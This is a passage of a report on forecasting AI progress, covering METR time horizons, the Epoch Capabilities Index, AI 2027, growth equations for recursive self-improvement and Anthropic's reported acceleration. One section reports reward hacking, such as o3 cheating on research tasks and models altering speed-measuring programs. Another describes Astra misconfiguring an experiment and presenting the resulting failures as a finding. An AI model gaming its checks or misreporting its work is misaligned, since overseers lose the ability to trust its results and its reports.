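The choice of trend matters more than errors in the starting value. Lowering the 320 minutes by 20% delays the dates in the 50% column by only one or two months. At the four-month doubling time, METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5, from 170 to 729 minutes, allows for a date about four months later or five months earlier. But switching from the trend since 2024 to the trend since 2019 adds 17 months, and nobody knows whether the faster growth since 2024 is temporary.

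These dates don't forecast when AI will do a month of an employee's work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers. Kwa and colleagues scored some of the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. However, performance on messy tasks improved at a similar rate, which suggests that messiness makes the forecast dates later but may not slow the rate of improvement.

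### Why the measure reached its ceiling

Since May 2026, METR has warned that its January suite does not reliably measure task horizons above 16 hours. A month of work is ten times longer, so the suite could not have confirmed even the earliest date in the table.

Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires both successes and failures, and a model that passes almost every task produces too few failures. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The other 26 times are estimates, so errors in the human times are likely to be largest for the tasks used to determine the best models' horizons.

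Reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a passing score without doing the task, makes this worse. For example, a system sometimes changes the program that measures its speed. In 2025 METR reported that o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of eight-hour research tasks, but in less than 1% of its attempts at the main set of software tasks. METR now flags suspicious attempts automatically and has several people review them, but the reviewers still have to decide how to count those attempts.

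Near the ceiling, whether reviewers count cheating as success can change the horizon by a large factor. Suppose a model passes 90% of 16-hour tasks. With a logistic slope (β) of 0.86, its 50% horizon is about 205 hours. If reviewers find that four in nine of those successes were cheats and count them as failures, the pass rate drops to 50% and the horizon to 16 hours. The difference is 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at a four-month doubling time.

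METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, responded to this problem. It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, Newsroom America reports. Models did worse than people on one task that involved scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said a full understanding would take much more work. Longer tasks let METR measure more capable models, but it must also pay people to spend weeks on each one or accept more estimates.

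### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An alternative is to combine many tests, so that the trend continues when models master one of them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) puts the results of many benchmarks on a single scale. In its original form, the index predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores themselves. METR's formula has nearly the same shape, but it takes difficulty from human working times, while the ECI infers difficulty from how AI models perform.

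The scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI found that the leading score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. This supports METR's finding that progress sped up in 2024, although the two measures share some models and kinds of task. No number of ECI points corresponds to an employee or a month of work, so forecasters can use the index to see whether progress is speeding up, but can't get a date for AGI from it by itself. To get a date, they have to convert the scores into time horizons, which brings back the uncertainties in METR's estimates.

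A single score also hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A forecaster interested in automated programming would therefore rank Fable first.

The scores also change between editions. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 166, tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and behind Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI changed the method on 4 November. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the new model gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between AI models. A week after the change, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported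 a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the pre-Astra trend.

A gain of eight points over Fable 5.1's October score would be about half a year of progress at the usual rate. The method changed in between, so some of that gain may come from the new calculation, and a fair comparison would require recalculating the old scores with the new method. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identifies a further weakness. A logistic formula implies infinite capability for a model with a perfect score, so the perfect score has to be replaced by a slightly lower one. Treating it as 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty on the logistic scale, while 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. This choice matters more as models reach 100% on more tests. The index has a ceiling problem too, though new and harder benchmarks can postpone it.

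### Testing models on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has also tested whether models with high scores can do useful work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Reviewers graded the results against the standard expected of an employee. The best models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

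That doesn't put them 65% of the way to replacing the staff, because they tended to meet the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the failures as an important finding about those models. If a researcher handed in that work, someone else would have to notice the mistake, and the researcher would have to redo the work.

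*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 17 November 2026) reported a new round of tests on six models. None met the staff standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest ECI scores. The tests cover one small research organisation, and grading open-ended work involves judgment. But they require models to find context and decide what matters, which most benchmarks leave out.

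Newsroom America's account suggests a reason for the gap. Developers have improved models in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This works well when a program can check the answer, but much less well when it takes months to learn whether a research idea was good. The easiest tests to score therefore measure the abilities that are easiest to train, so a trend in those scores probably overstates progress elsewhere.

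AI is also getting better at real work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, to a standard that a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% when the test was released to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. That is roughly a sixfold increase, and another like it would bring the rate to about 100%. A percentage can't grow exponentially for long, so extending the early growth rate would be a mistake. The result is still evidence against the view that only benchmark scores are rising.

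Epoch AI also found that a job can cross the threshold while average scores stay well below it. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. In an earlier test by their colleague Anson Ho, AI failed every task he took from his own job, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

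### How AI 2027 turned horizons into dates

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland and others. In the scenario, by March 2027 a leading company has a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does any coding job as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. AI systems then take over AI research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. Kokotajlo's median forecast at publication was 2028, so he considered the scenario somewhat fast.

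One method behind AI 2027's forecast date extends METR's trend. The forecaster estimates the task horizon an AI system needs to replace a programmer, adds time for the difference between test tasks and real projects, and counts the doublings left to reach that horizon. The forecast also allows for research speeding up as AI systems begin to help with it.

The most contested assumption was that the doublings themselves might get shorter. In one version each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes d months, n doublings take

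T = 10d × (1 − 0.9^n)

If d is four months, five doublings take 16 months instead of 20, ten take 26 instead of 40, and infinitely many take 40. This is hyperbolic growth, like von Foerster's population curve.

A reasonable argument supports the assumption. A two-year project requires mostly the same skills as a one-year project, so each further doubling of task length may be easier for an AI system that can plan, notice mistakes and recover from them. At some point, task length might stop being an obstacle. But METR reports that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola for models released up to March 2025. The faster growth since 2024 could be the start of a hyperbola, or a one-time speedup when developers began training models to reason.

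The formula also makes the forecast date nearly insensitive to the starting horizon, as the pseudonymous physicist titotal pointed out in June 2025. With d at four months, a starting horizon a thousand times shorter than the measured one still reaches infinity in 40 months. The forecast therefore depends far more on the assumed shape of the curve than on METR's data.

The AI Futures Project replaced this model in December 2025. The new model ties the growth of task horizons to effective compute, and its forecast dates for fully automated coding were about three years later than the original's. The main reason was a more cautious estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

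### How AI 2027 has done

Because *AI 2027* included numbers for 2025, people could check it early. A reader commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the scenario's steepest curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5, released that August, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The best model METR had measured by December reached about half an hour on the original suite, roughly an eighth of the prediction.

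Another reader checked the forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix problems in real software. The best score was about 64% when the scenario appeared, and AI 2027 predicted 85% by the end of August. GPT-5 reached about 75%, about half the predicted gain.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. Across benchmarks, computing and company finances, progress had averaged about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions, such as the early usefulness of coding agents, were on schedule. If everything in the scenario happened at 65% speed, the superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028 and superintelligence in mid-2029. Because the project graded itself, its findings call for some caution, though the result it published counted against its own forecast.

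The scenario became harder to grade in late 2026. METR's November report on Anthropic found that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Naam argues from data on real work at OpenAI and Google that reality is falling further behind the forecasts every month. Both could be right, because Zvi's comparison concerns the speed of research on checkable tasks, while Naam's concerns the length of real tasks that AI completes. The scenario assumed that the two would rise together, and that assumption now looks weaker than its forecast of the pace of research.

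### Experts were too slow

*AI 2027* overestimated AI progress in 2025, although most forecasters have underestimated it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, to predict scores on several AI tests. It compared their answers with the outcomes in 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results about a 10% chance, and the AI specialists had given them about 25%.

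The clearest miss was in mathematics. The superforecasters' median date for an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the AI specialists' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Extending the trend in test scores would probably have given a better forecast. But these questions were about tests with checkable answers, where progress has been fastest, so the errors don't show that the same experts are too cautious about the automation of whole jobs.

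Nobody can grade the forecasts for AGI itself yet, and they refer to different things.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario (April 2025) | A superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| Some leaders of AI companies (early 2026) | AGI, by their own definitions | Within one to four years |
| Metaculus (early 2026) | One system that passes a two-hour Turing test, academic and programming tests, and can assemble a model car | About 2033 |
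| AI researchers (2023 survey) | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers (2023 survey) | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 survey and this one, a year later, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Changing the wording while keeping the same definition can also move the answers by 10 to 15 years, so the shift towards earlier dates is easier to trust than any of the dates.

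### The case for a slowdown

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, argue that AI has already passed its fastest growth. They model its history as a sum of logistic curves:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each curve stands for one wave of technology. Its ceiling is aᵢ, it grows fastest at mᵢ, and wᵢ sets how long it lasts. The approach is appealing because AI research has gone through three booms, including the present one, and two slumps since the 1950s, and a single exponential fits that history badly. The fit puts the current wave's fastest point at around 2024 and its decline at around 2035 to 2040, unless a fundamental innovation starts another wave.

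The forecast uses cumulative counts of well-known AI systems since 1950 and of AI research papers since 2008, both ending in 2023. Neither count measures what AI can do. If the forecast is meant to cover capability, the results from 2025 and 2026 contradict it. METR's estimate of the leading horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes between February and November 2025, a gain more than four times as large as in all the years before. The ECI also rose faster after early 2024 than before. The forecast may still be right about the number of systems and papers, but a fall in either number would not mean that the best models had stopped improving.

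The form of the equation also affects the forecast. Ge and colleagues, who also expected a slowdown, multiply their logistic curves together, so each new technology makes the existing ones more valuable. Jin and colleagues add theirs, so a new wave has to be larger than everything before it just to keep the percentage growth rate steady. Their forecast of a decline also depends on estimating a ceiling from only the rising part of the curve, which is why METR does not fit a logistic curve to its horizons.

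Doubts about the 50% success rate are harder to dismiss. Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, and finding and fixing a failure can take more work than a success saves. Retrying helps less than one might expect from a 50% rate, because it can only help on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

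Kwa and colleagues answered part of this objection by showing that the 80% horizon had grown at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days. A stricter standard would then delay every date by a fixed amount. Individual models have not always fit that pattern. On the original suite, the 50% horizon roughly doubled between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, from 138 to 289 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose only from 25 to 27. One pair of models is weak evidence of a lasting gap in growth, but if the gap did persist, a chart of 50% horizons would show AI reaching month-long tasks years before anyone could rely on it to do them.

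METR says it can't measure a 99% horizon accurately, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Some newer tests measure reliability by asking the same question several times. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra gave correct answers in all five attempts on 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and business analysis, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard, that would require about 91% accuracy on each attempt.

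### When developers stop

Trend lines also leave out decisions to slow down. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks for safety reasons. In September it said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It still launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, IBTimes UK reports.

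At a four-month doubling time, losing two weeks of progress would leave the task horizon about 8% shorter than it would otherwise have been, a difference far too small for METR to detect. Losing six months would cut the horizon to just over a third of its expected length, and the break would be visible on the chart. In both cases, the forecast date would move by no more than the length of the pause, and it might move by less, because new data centres would open during the pause and researchers could still test ideas on smaller models.

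The effect also depends on how many companies stop and what they stop doing. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace before METR finished its review of the company, yet METR found that progress there had nearly doubled, according to Infobae. A company can also withhold a finished model but keep using it internally. METR's public chart covers only released models, so this would look like a slowdown even if the company's own research continued at full speed.

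## AI that does AI research: the intelligence explosion as a growth equation

If AI systems speed up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. I. J. Good made this argument in 1965, five years before he predicted human-level machines for 1993. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

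Good's argument doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the last, how long each takes to build, or how much harder the next improvement is to find. If each machine works 10% faster than the one before, but each new design takes 20% more work, then every generation takes about 9% longer than the last, and the machines improve more and more slowly.

People now call the process recursive self-improvement, but they define the term differently. METR notes that some use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without people, which the company says it has not yet achieved.

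### The equation for ideas

The economist Charles Jones published a standard equation for the growth of technology in 1995. It can be written as

(dA/dt) / A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of performance takes half as much training compute. R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is positive, the same effort produces slower percentage growth as A rises.

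Growth stays steady only if effort keeps rising, and A then grows λ/β times as fast as R. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. When growth is steady, cumulative research input doubles at the same pace as current effort, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative input.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how fast research productivity falls. They defined it as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, which they calculated as research spending divided by a skilled worker's wage. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014, but the effective number of researchers working to sustain it rose roughly eighteenfold, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or nearly 7% a year. Bloom and his colleagues also found declines in farming and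 medicine.

These results don't rule out an intelligence explosion. Over those 43 years, chips went through about 21 doublings in density for about four doublings in research effort, so r was about 5. A technology can get much harder to improve while each doubling of research effort still yields several doublings in performance. For the American economy as a whole, the study's estimates imply an r of only about 0.3. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the similar point that progress can accelerate even when each improvement takes more work, provided that enough contributors work in parallel and share their results.

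### When AI supplies all the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If better algorithms make models cheaper to run as well as to train, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A. With no duplicated work, λ is 1 and β is 1/r, so the equation becomes

(dA/dt) / A = constant × A^(1 − 1/r)

Each time A doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(1 − 1/r), so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. This is about 0.89 times as long if r is 1.2 and about 1.19 times as long if r is 0.8. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

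| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.19 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 12.3 years | 5 years | 3.1 years |
| Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | 82 years | 10 years | 4.1 years |
| Infinitely many doublings | never | never | 4.6 years |

The threshold is r = 1 because doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers. At that value, the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty, and growth is exponential. Above it, growth is hyperbolic, as in Kremer's model of population. For a given r, duplicated work makes the growth rate change more gradually but doesn't move the threshold. If r is 1.2 and λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, compared with 0.89 times if no work is duplicated.

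A millionfold gain would take 82 years if r is 0.8 and four years if r is 1.2, so a forecaster who can't distinguish between those values can't predict how long it would take.

### What moves the threshold

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work outside its final training runs. If thinking contributes a share s of research effort and the number of experiments is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies effort by only 2^s. The threshold then becomes r > 1/s. By a 2024 estimate, salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If that share also measures the contribution of thinking, r has to exceed about 3.

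Better algorithms could bring the threshold back down by letting the same chips run more experiments. This helps less if researchers must test ideas on the largest models to learn whether they work. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far researchers' work can replace the computing used for experiments, but their results were inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists training data as another possible limit.

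Tasks that AI can't do also limit how much it can speed up progress. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using one unit of compute, and AI makes the first 100 times more efficient. The compute needed falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Progress can speed up sharply while AI improves the first process, then stall until it can improve the second.

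The simple model also assumes that enough weak researchers can match one strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, if so, enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates the share of research tasks that AI can do (capability) from the amount of work it does per unit of compute (efficiency). Greater efficiency multiplies the researchers available for tasks AI can already do, but only greater capability adds new tasks.

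Even with r above 1, each cycle of the loop takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the table's example with an r of 1.2, the seventeenth doubling takes less than a month. If developers still need several months to train each new model, growth will fall behind the formula's prediction well before 4.6 years, although it could still be faster than exponential.

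### Two economic models from 2026

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the equation to several sectors, where progress in one can speed up research in another. For example, better software can speed up research on chips, and vice versa. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

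Growth becomes explosive if the strength of the whole network, called its dominant eigenvalue, exceeds 1. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of further software improvement by 0.8%, and the equivalent figure for chips is 0.5%. Either sector would slow down by itself. But if a 1% improvement in each also raises the other's rate of improvement by 0.4%, the combined strength is 1.08, enough for explosive growth. Forecasters who estimate r for software alone could therefore miss an explosion that depends on other sectors.

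In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, which hasn't happened yet, so it doesn't forecast a date. Davidson's earlier model tried to predict when full automation would happen, and put it around 2040. The simulation's result also depends on the speed of automation, because bottlenecks don't overturn it if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

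Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether today's loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs. This requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

- the returns to research, r
- the response of research effort to AI capability
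- the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency

They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The third quantity is about 6.5, so doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. The middle quantity must then be at least 1/6.5, which means the loop sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least about 15%.

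Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the speedup from AI has actually grown by about 9% per ECI point, compounded. The ECI rose 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, while Anthropic's engineers reported that their speedup from AI went from little or nothing to fourfold. The speedup would have had to be almost twelvefold to reach the threshold.

The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their speedup, and people's work is only part of research effort. If it contributes a third, a fourfold gain raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. However, growth may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points could obscure. Two of the nine economists work at METR, and in a note published there they call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

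### How little data lies behind r

Estimates of r vary enough to reverse that conclusion, falling on both sides of the threshold even before allowing for experiments. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for AI software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

The main reason is uncertainty about algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The highest estimate, by Ho in 2026, includes improvements made after a model's initial training on text. The table keeps Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that research effort triples every year.

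| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly factor | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 | 0.4 | 42% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, leading models | 2.5 | 0.8 | 18% |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 1.0 | 15% |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3.5 | 1.1 | 13% |
| Ho (2026) | 10 | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. Research effort is no easier to measure. Epoch AI estimates that total staff at leading laboratories grows two- to threefold a year, but not all of them are researchers, and laboratories don't publish how much computing they use to run AI on their own research. If effort had only doubled each year, threefold annual algorithmic progress would mean an r of 1.6.

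These estimates also come from years when training compute was growing fast. If better algorithms generally save more compute in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would make less progress than the historical r implies. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have looked for algorithms suited to large runs because they expected their compute to grow. In that case, researchers with fixed compute might look for different algorithms.

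### What the laboratories report

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Neither figure measures the share of research that AI does, because a model could write all of a company's code while people still chose every experiment. Code that takes little effort to write may also be less useful.

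Anthropic has tested research judgment more directly by comparing Claude's decisions in AI research with those of its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. Models also generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but do poorly on complex debugging.

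OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share could have started very small, and it measures how much OpenAI used AI rather than what the AI achieved. In the growth equation, this use counts as extra research effort, so if progress didn't speed up enough to match, the estimate of r would fall. OpenAI's data on real tasks are a better measure of results. If Naam is right that progress on those tasks lags far behind METR's trend, heavy use has not yet brought a matching gain in ability.

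Surveys of AI users give larger effects, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put the figure at about 12 times in October, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered Anthropic's informal Slack polls very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

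### Did Anthropic's pace double?

Anthropic's threshold for serious concern is AI that speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. That statement is now hard to rely on, because METR's investigation has since found that the August report understated the acceleration already under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

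The estimates rose quickly. In September, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5-fold, and its documentation for Haiku 5.5 later gave 1.7-fold. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The confidence interval around 1.9 includes 2, so the benchmark data can't show whether it has.

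Forecasters had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In a 2025 study by METR, the median superforecaster gave an 8% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median expert gave 20%. METR's estimate doesn't resolve those forecasts, because it concerns benchmark scores at one company.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but says this number is very uncertain. If that estimate is right, Anthropic's pace would have risen about 1.2-fold without AI's contribution, instead of 1.9-fold. Rodriguez writes that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, so outsiders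 can't verify it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands against its safety policy.

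A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Anthropic's computing budget was still growing while METR measured its progress, whereas the threshold concerns what would happen if all outside inputs stopped growing. People also remain essential. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

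Self-reported gains can offer a rough check. At the threshold, research effort has to double for every 4.5 ECI points. The newest internal model would therefore have met the threshold only if it was no more than 4.5 points better than Mythos 5 and if a doubling in the gains staff reported reflected a real doubling in research effort. The second condition is very doubtful.

### Thorstad's diminishing returns

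The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that an intelligence explosion requires extraordinarily fast growth over a long time, and that diminishing returns make this unlikely. He cites the eighteenfold rise in the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law. He also points out that exponential growth in computing has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess ratings and weather forecasts.

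The evidence from chips is weaker than it looks, because an r of 5 is far above the threshold. The evidence shows that human researchers could not have accelerated progress without growing in number. An intelligence explosion would remove that limit, since better AI would supply more researchers.

The point about linear gains depends partly on the scale. A chess rating that rises by 100 points a year is growing linearly, but the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, changing the scale of capability doesn't change the strength of the loop, because a larger response in one link is offset by a smaller one in the next. An intelligence explosion depends on how much more research a better system can do. Thorstad is still right that Good gave no reason to expect the increase to be large enough, and the economists' models don't prove that it will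 be.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who trains language models, accepts that AI is improving AI but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. His Interconnects article *Lossy self-improvement* builds on the complexity brake that Allen and Greaves described. He thinks the work AI can automate is too narrow, because an agent can repeatedly lower one test score, but the best researchers have to make many ideas work together without harming the model's other abilities. He remembers similar excitement about "AutoML", software that searched for better network designs, but it never changed his work as a doctoral student.

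Adding agents also brings smaller and smaller gains. A researcher can benefit from three or four agents, Lambert argues, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for them every day. Copies of one model also tend to propose similar solutions. He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design by which the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the whole:

speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

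Here f is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and k is how much faster that part becomes. If Anthropic's staff really are 12 times as productive at the tasks where they use AI, a 1.9-fold speedup for the whole company would mean these tasks make up about 52% of the work. Even infinitely fast AI would then raise the speedup only to 2.1. The calculation supports Lambert if the share stays at 52%, but it should grow as AI becomes more capable. At 90%, with the same 12-fold gain, the company would work almost six times as fast as it would without AI.

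METR's findings partly counter Lambert's argument. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next 12 months, although it had changed its mind several times during the investigation and had little confidence in this conclusion. Benchmark scores also rose faster in the year to October 2026 than they would have on their old linear trend. But those scores cover tasks that are easy to check, where Lambert expected AI to be most useful. He doubts that improving existing methods will lead to new ones, such as a way for models to keep learning after their initial training.

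His last source of friction is people's control over resources. Managers will still decide which experiments get billions of dollars' worth of computing, and outsiders can slow construction. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. This limits the economic loop more than the software loop, which could keep running on chips that a company already owns.

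Lambert thinks steady improvement could produce AI capable of replacing most remote workers even if no explosion follows, so he doesn't conclude that AGI is far away.

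## Medicine: the forecast that radiologists would be replaced

Forecasts about jobs need assumptions about employers, customers and the law as well as machines. The best-known test comes from medicine. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who developed the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. Ten years later AI matches radiologists in many tests, but the United States has more radiologists than before and still can't fill its vacancies.

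### Computing curves in medical writing

Some medical writers start from the growth of computing. Gutierrez, a critical-care physician, opens *Artificial Intelligence in the Intensive Care Unit* (2020) with a version of Kurzweil's chart of calculations per second per $1,000, which shows a 10^18-fold gain since the early 1900s, or about 60 doublings. He expects carbon nanotubes and quantum computing to keep Moore's law going. He ends by looking forward to a "semi-autonomous ICU" in which machines provide most of the care that people provide now, but he gives no date.

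The chart helps explain why researchers could build the models Gutierrez reviews, but it doesn't show that the models are good enough for patients. One model, applied to more than 200,000 hospital records, correctly cleared 98% of patients who did not have sepsis but caught only 26% of those who did. Gutierrez also doubts that models in intensive care will ever be more than 60–70% reliable, because doctors disagree about the diagnoses the models learn from. In one study of a severe lung condition, doctors' agreement was only halfway between chance and perfect. More computing can't settle such disagreements. But his limit is too general, since a model can also learn from outcomes such as death, which are not a matter of opinion.

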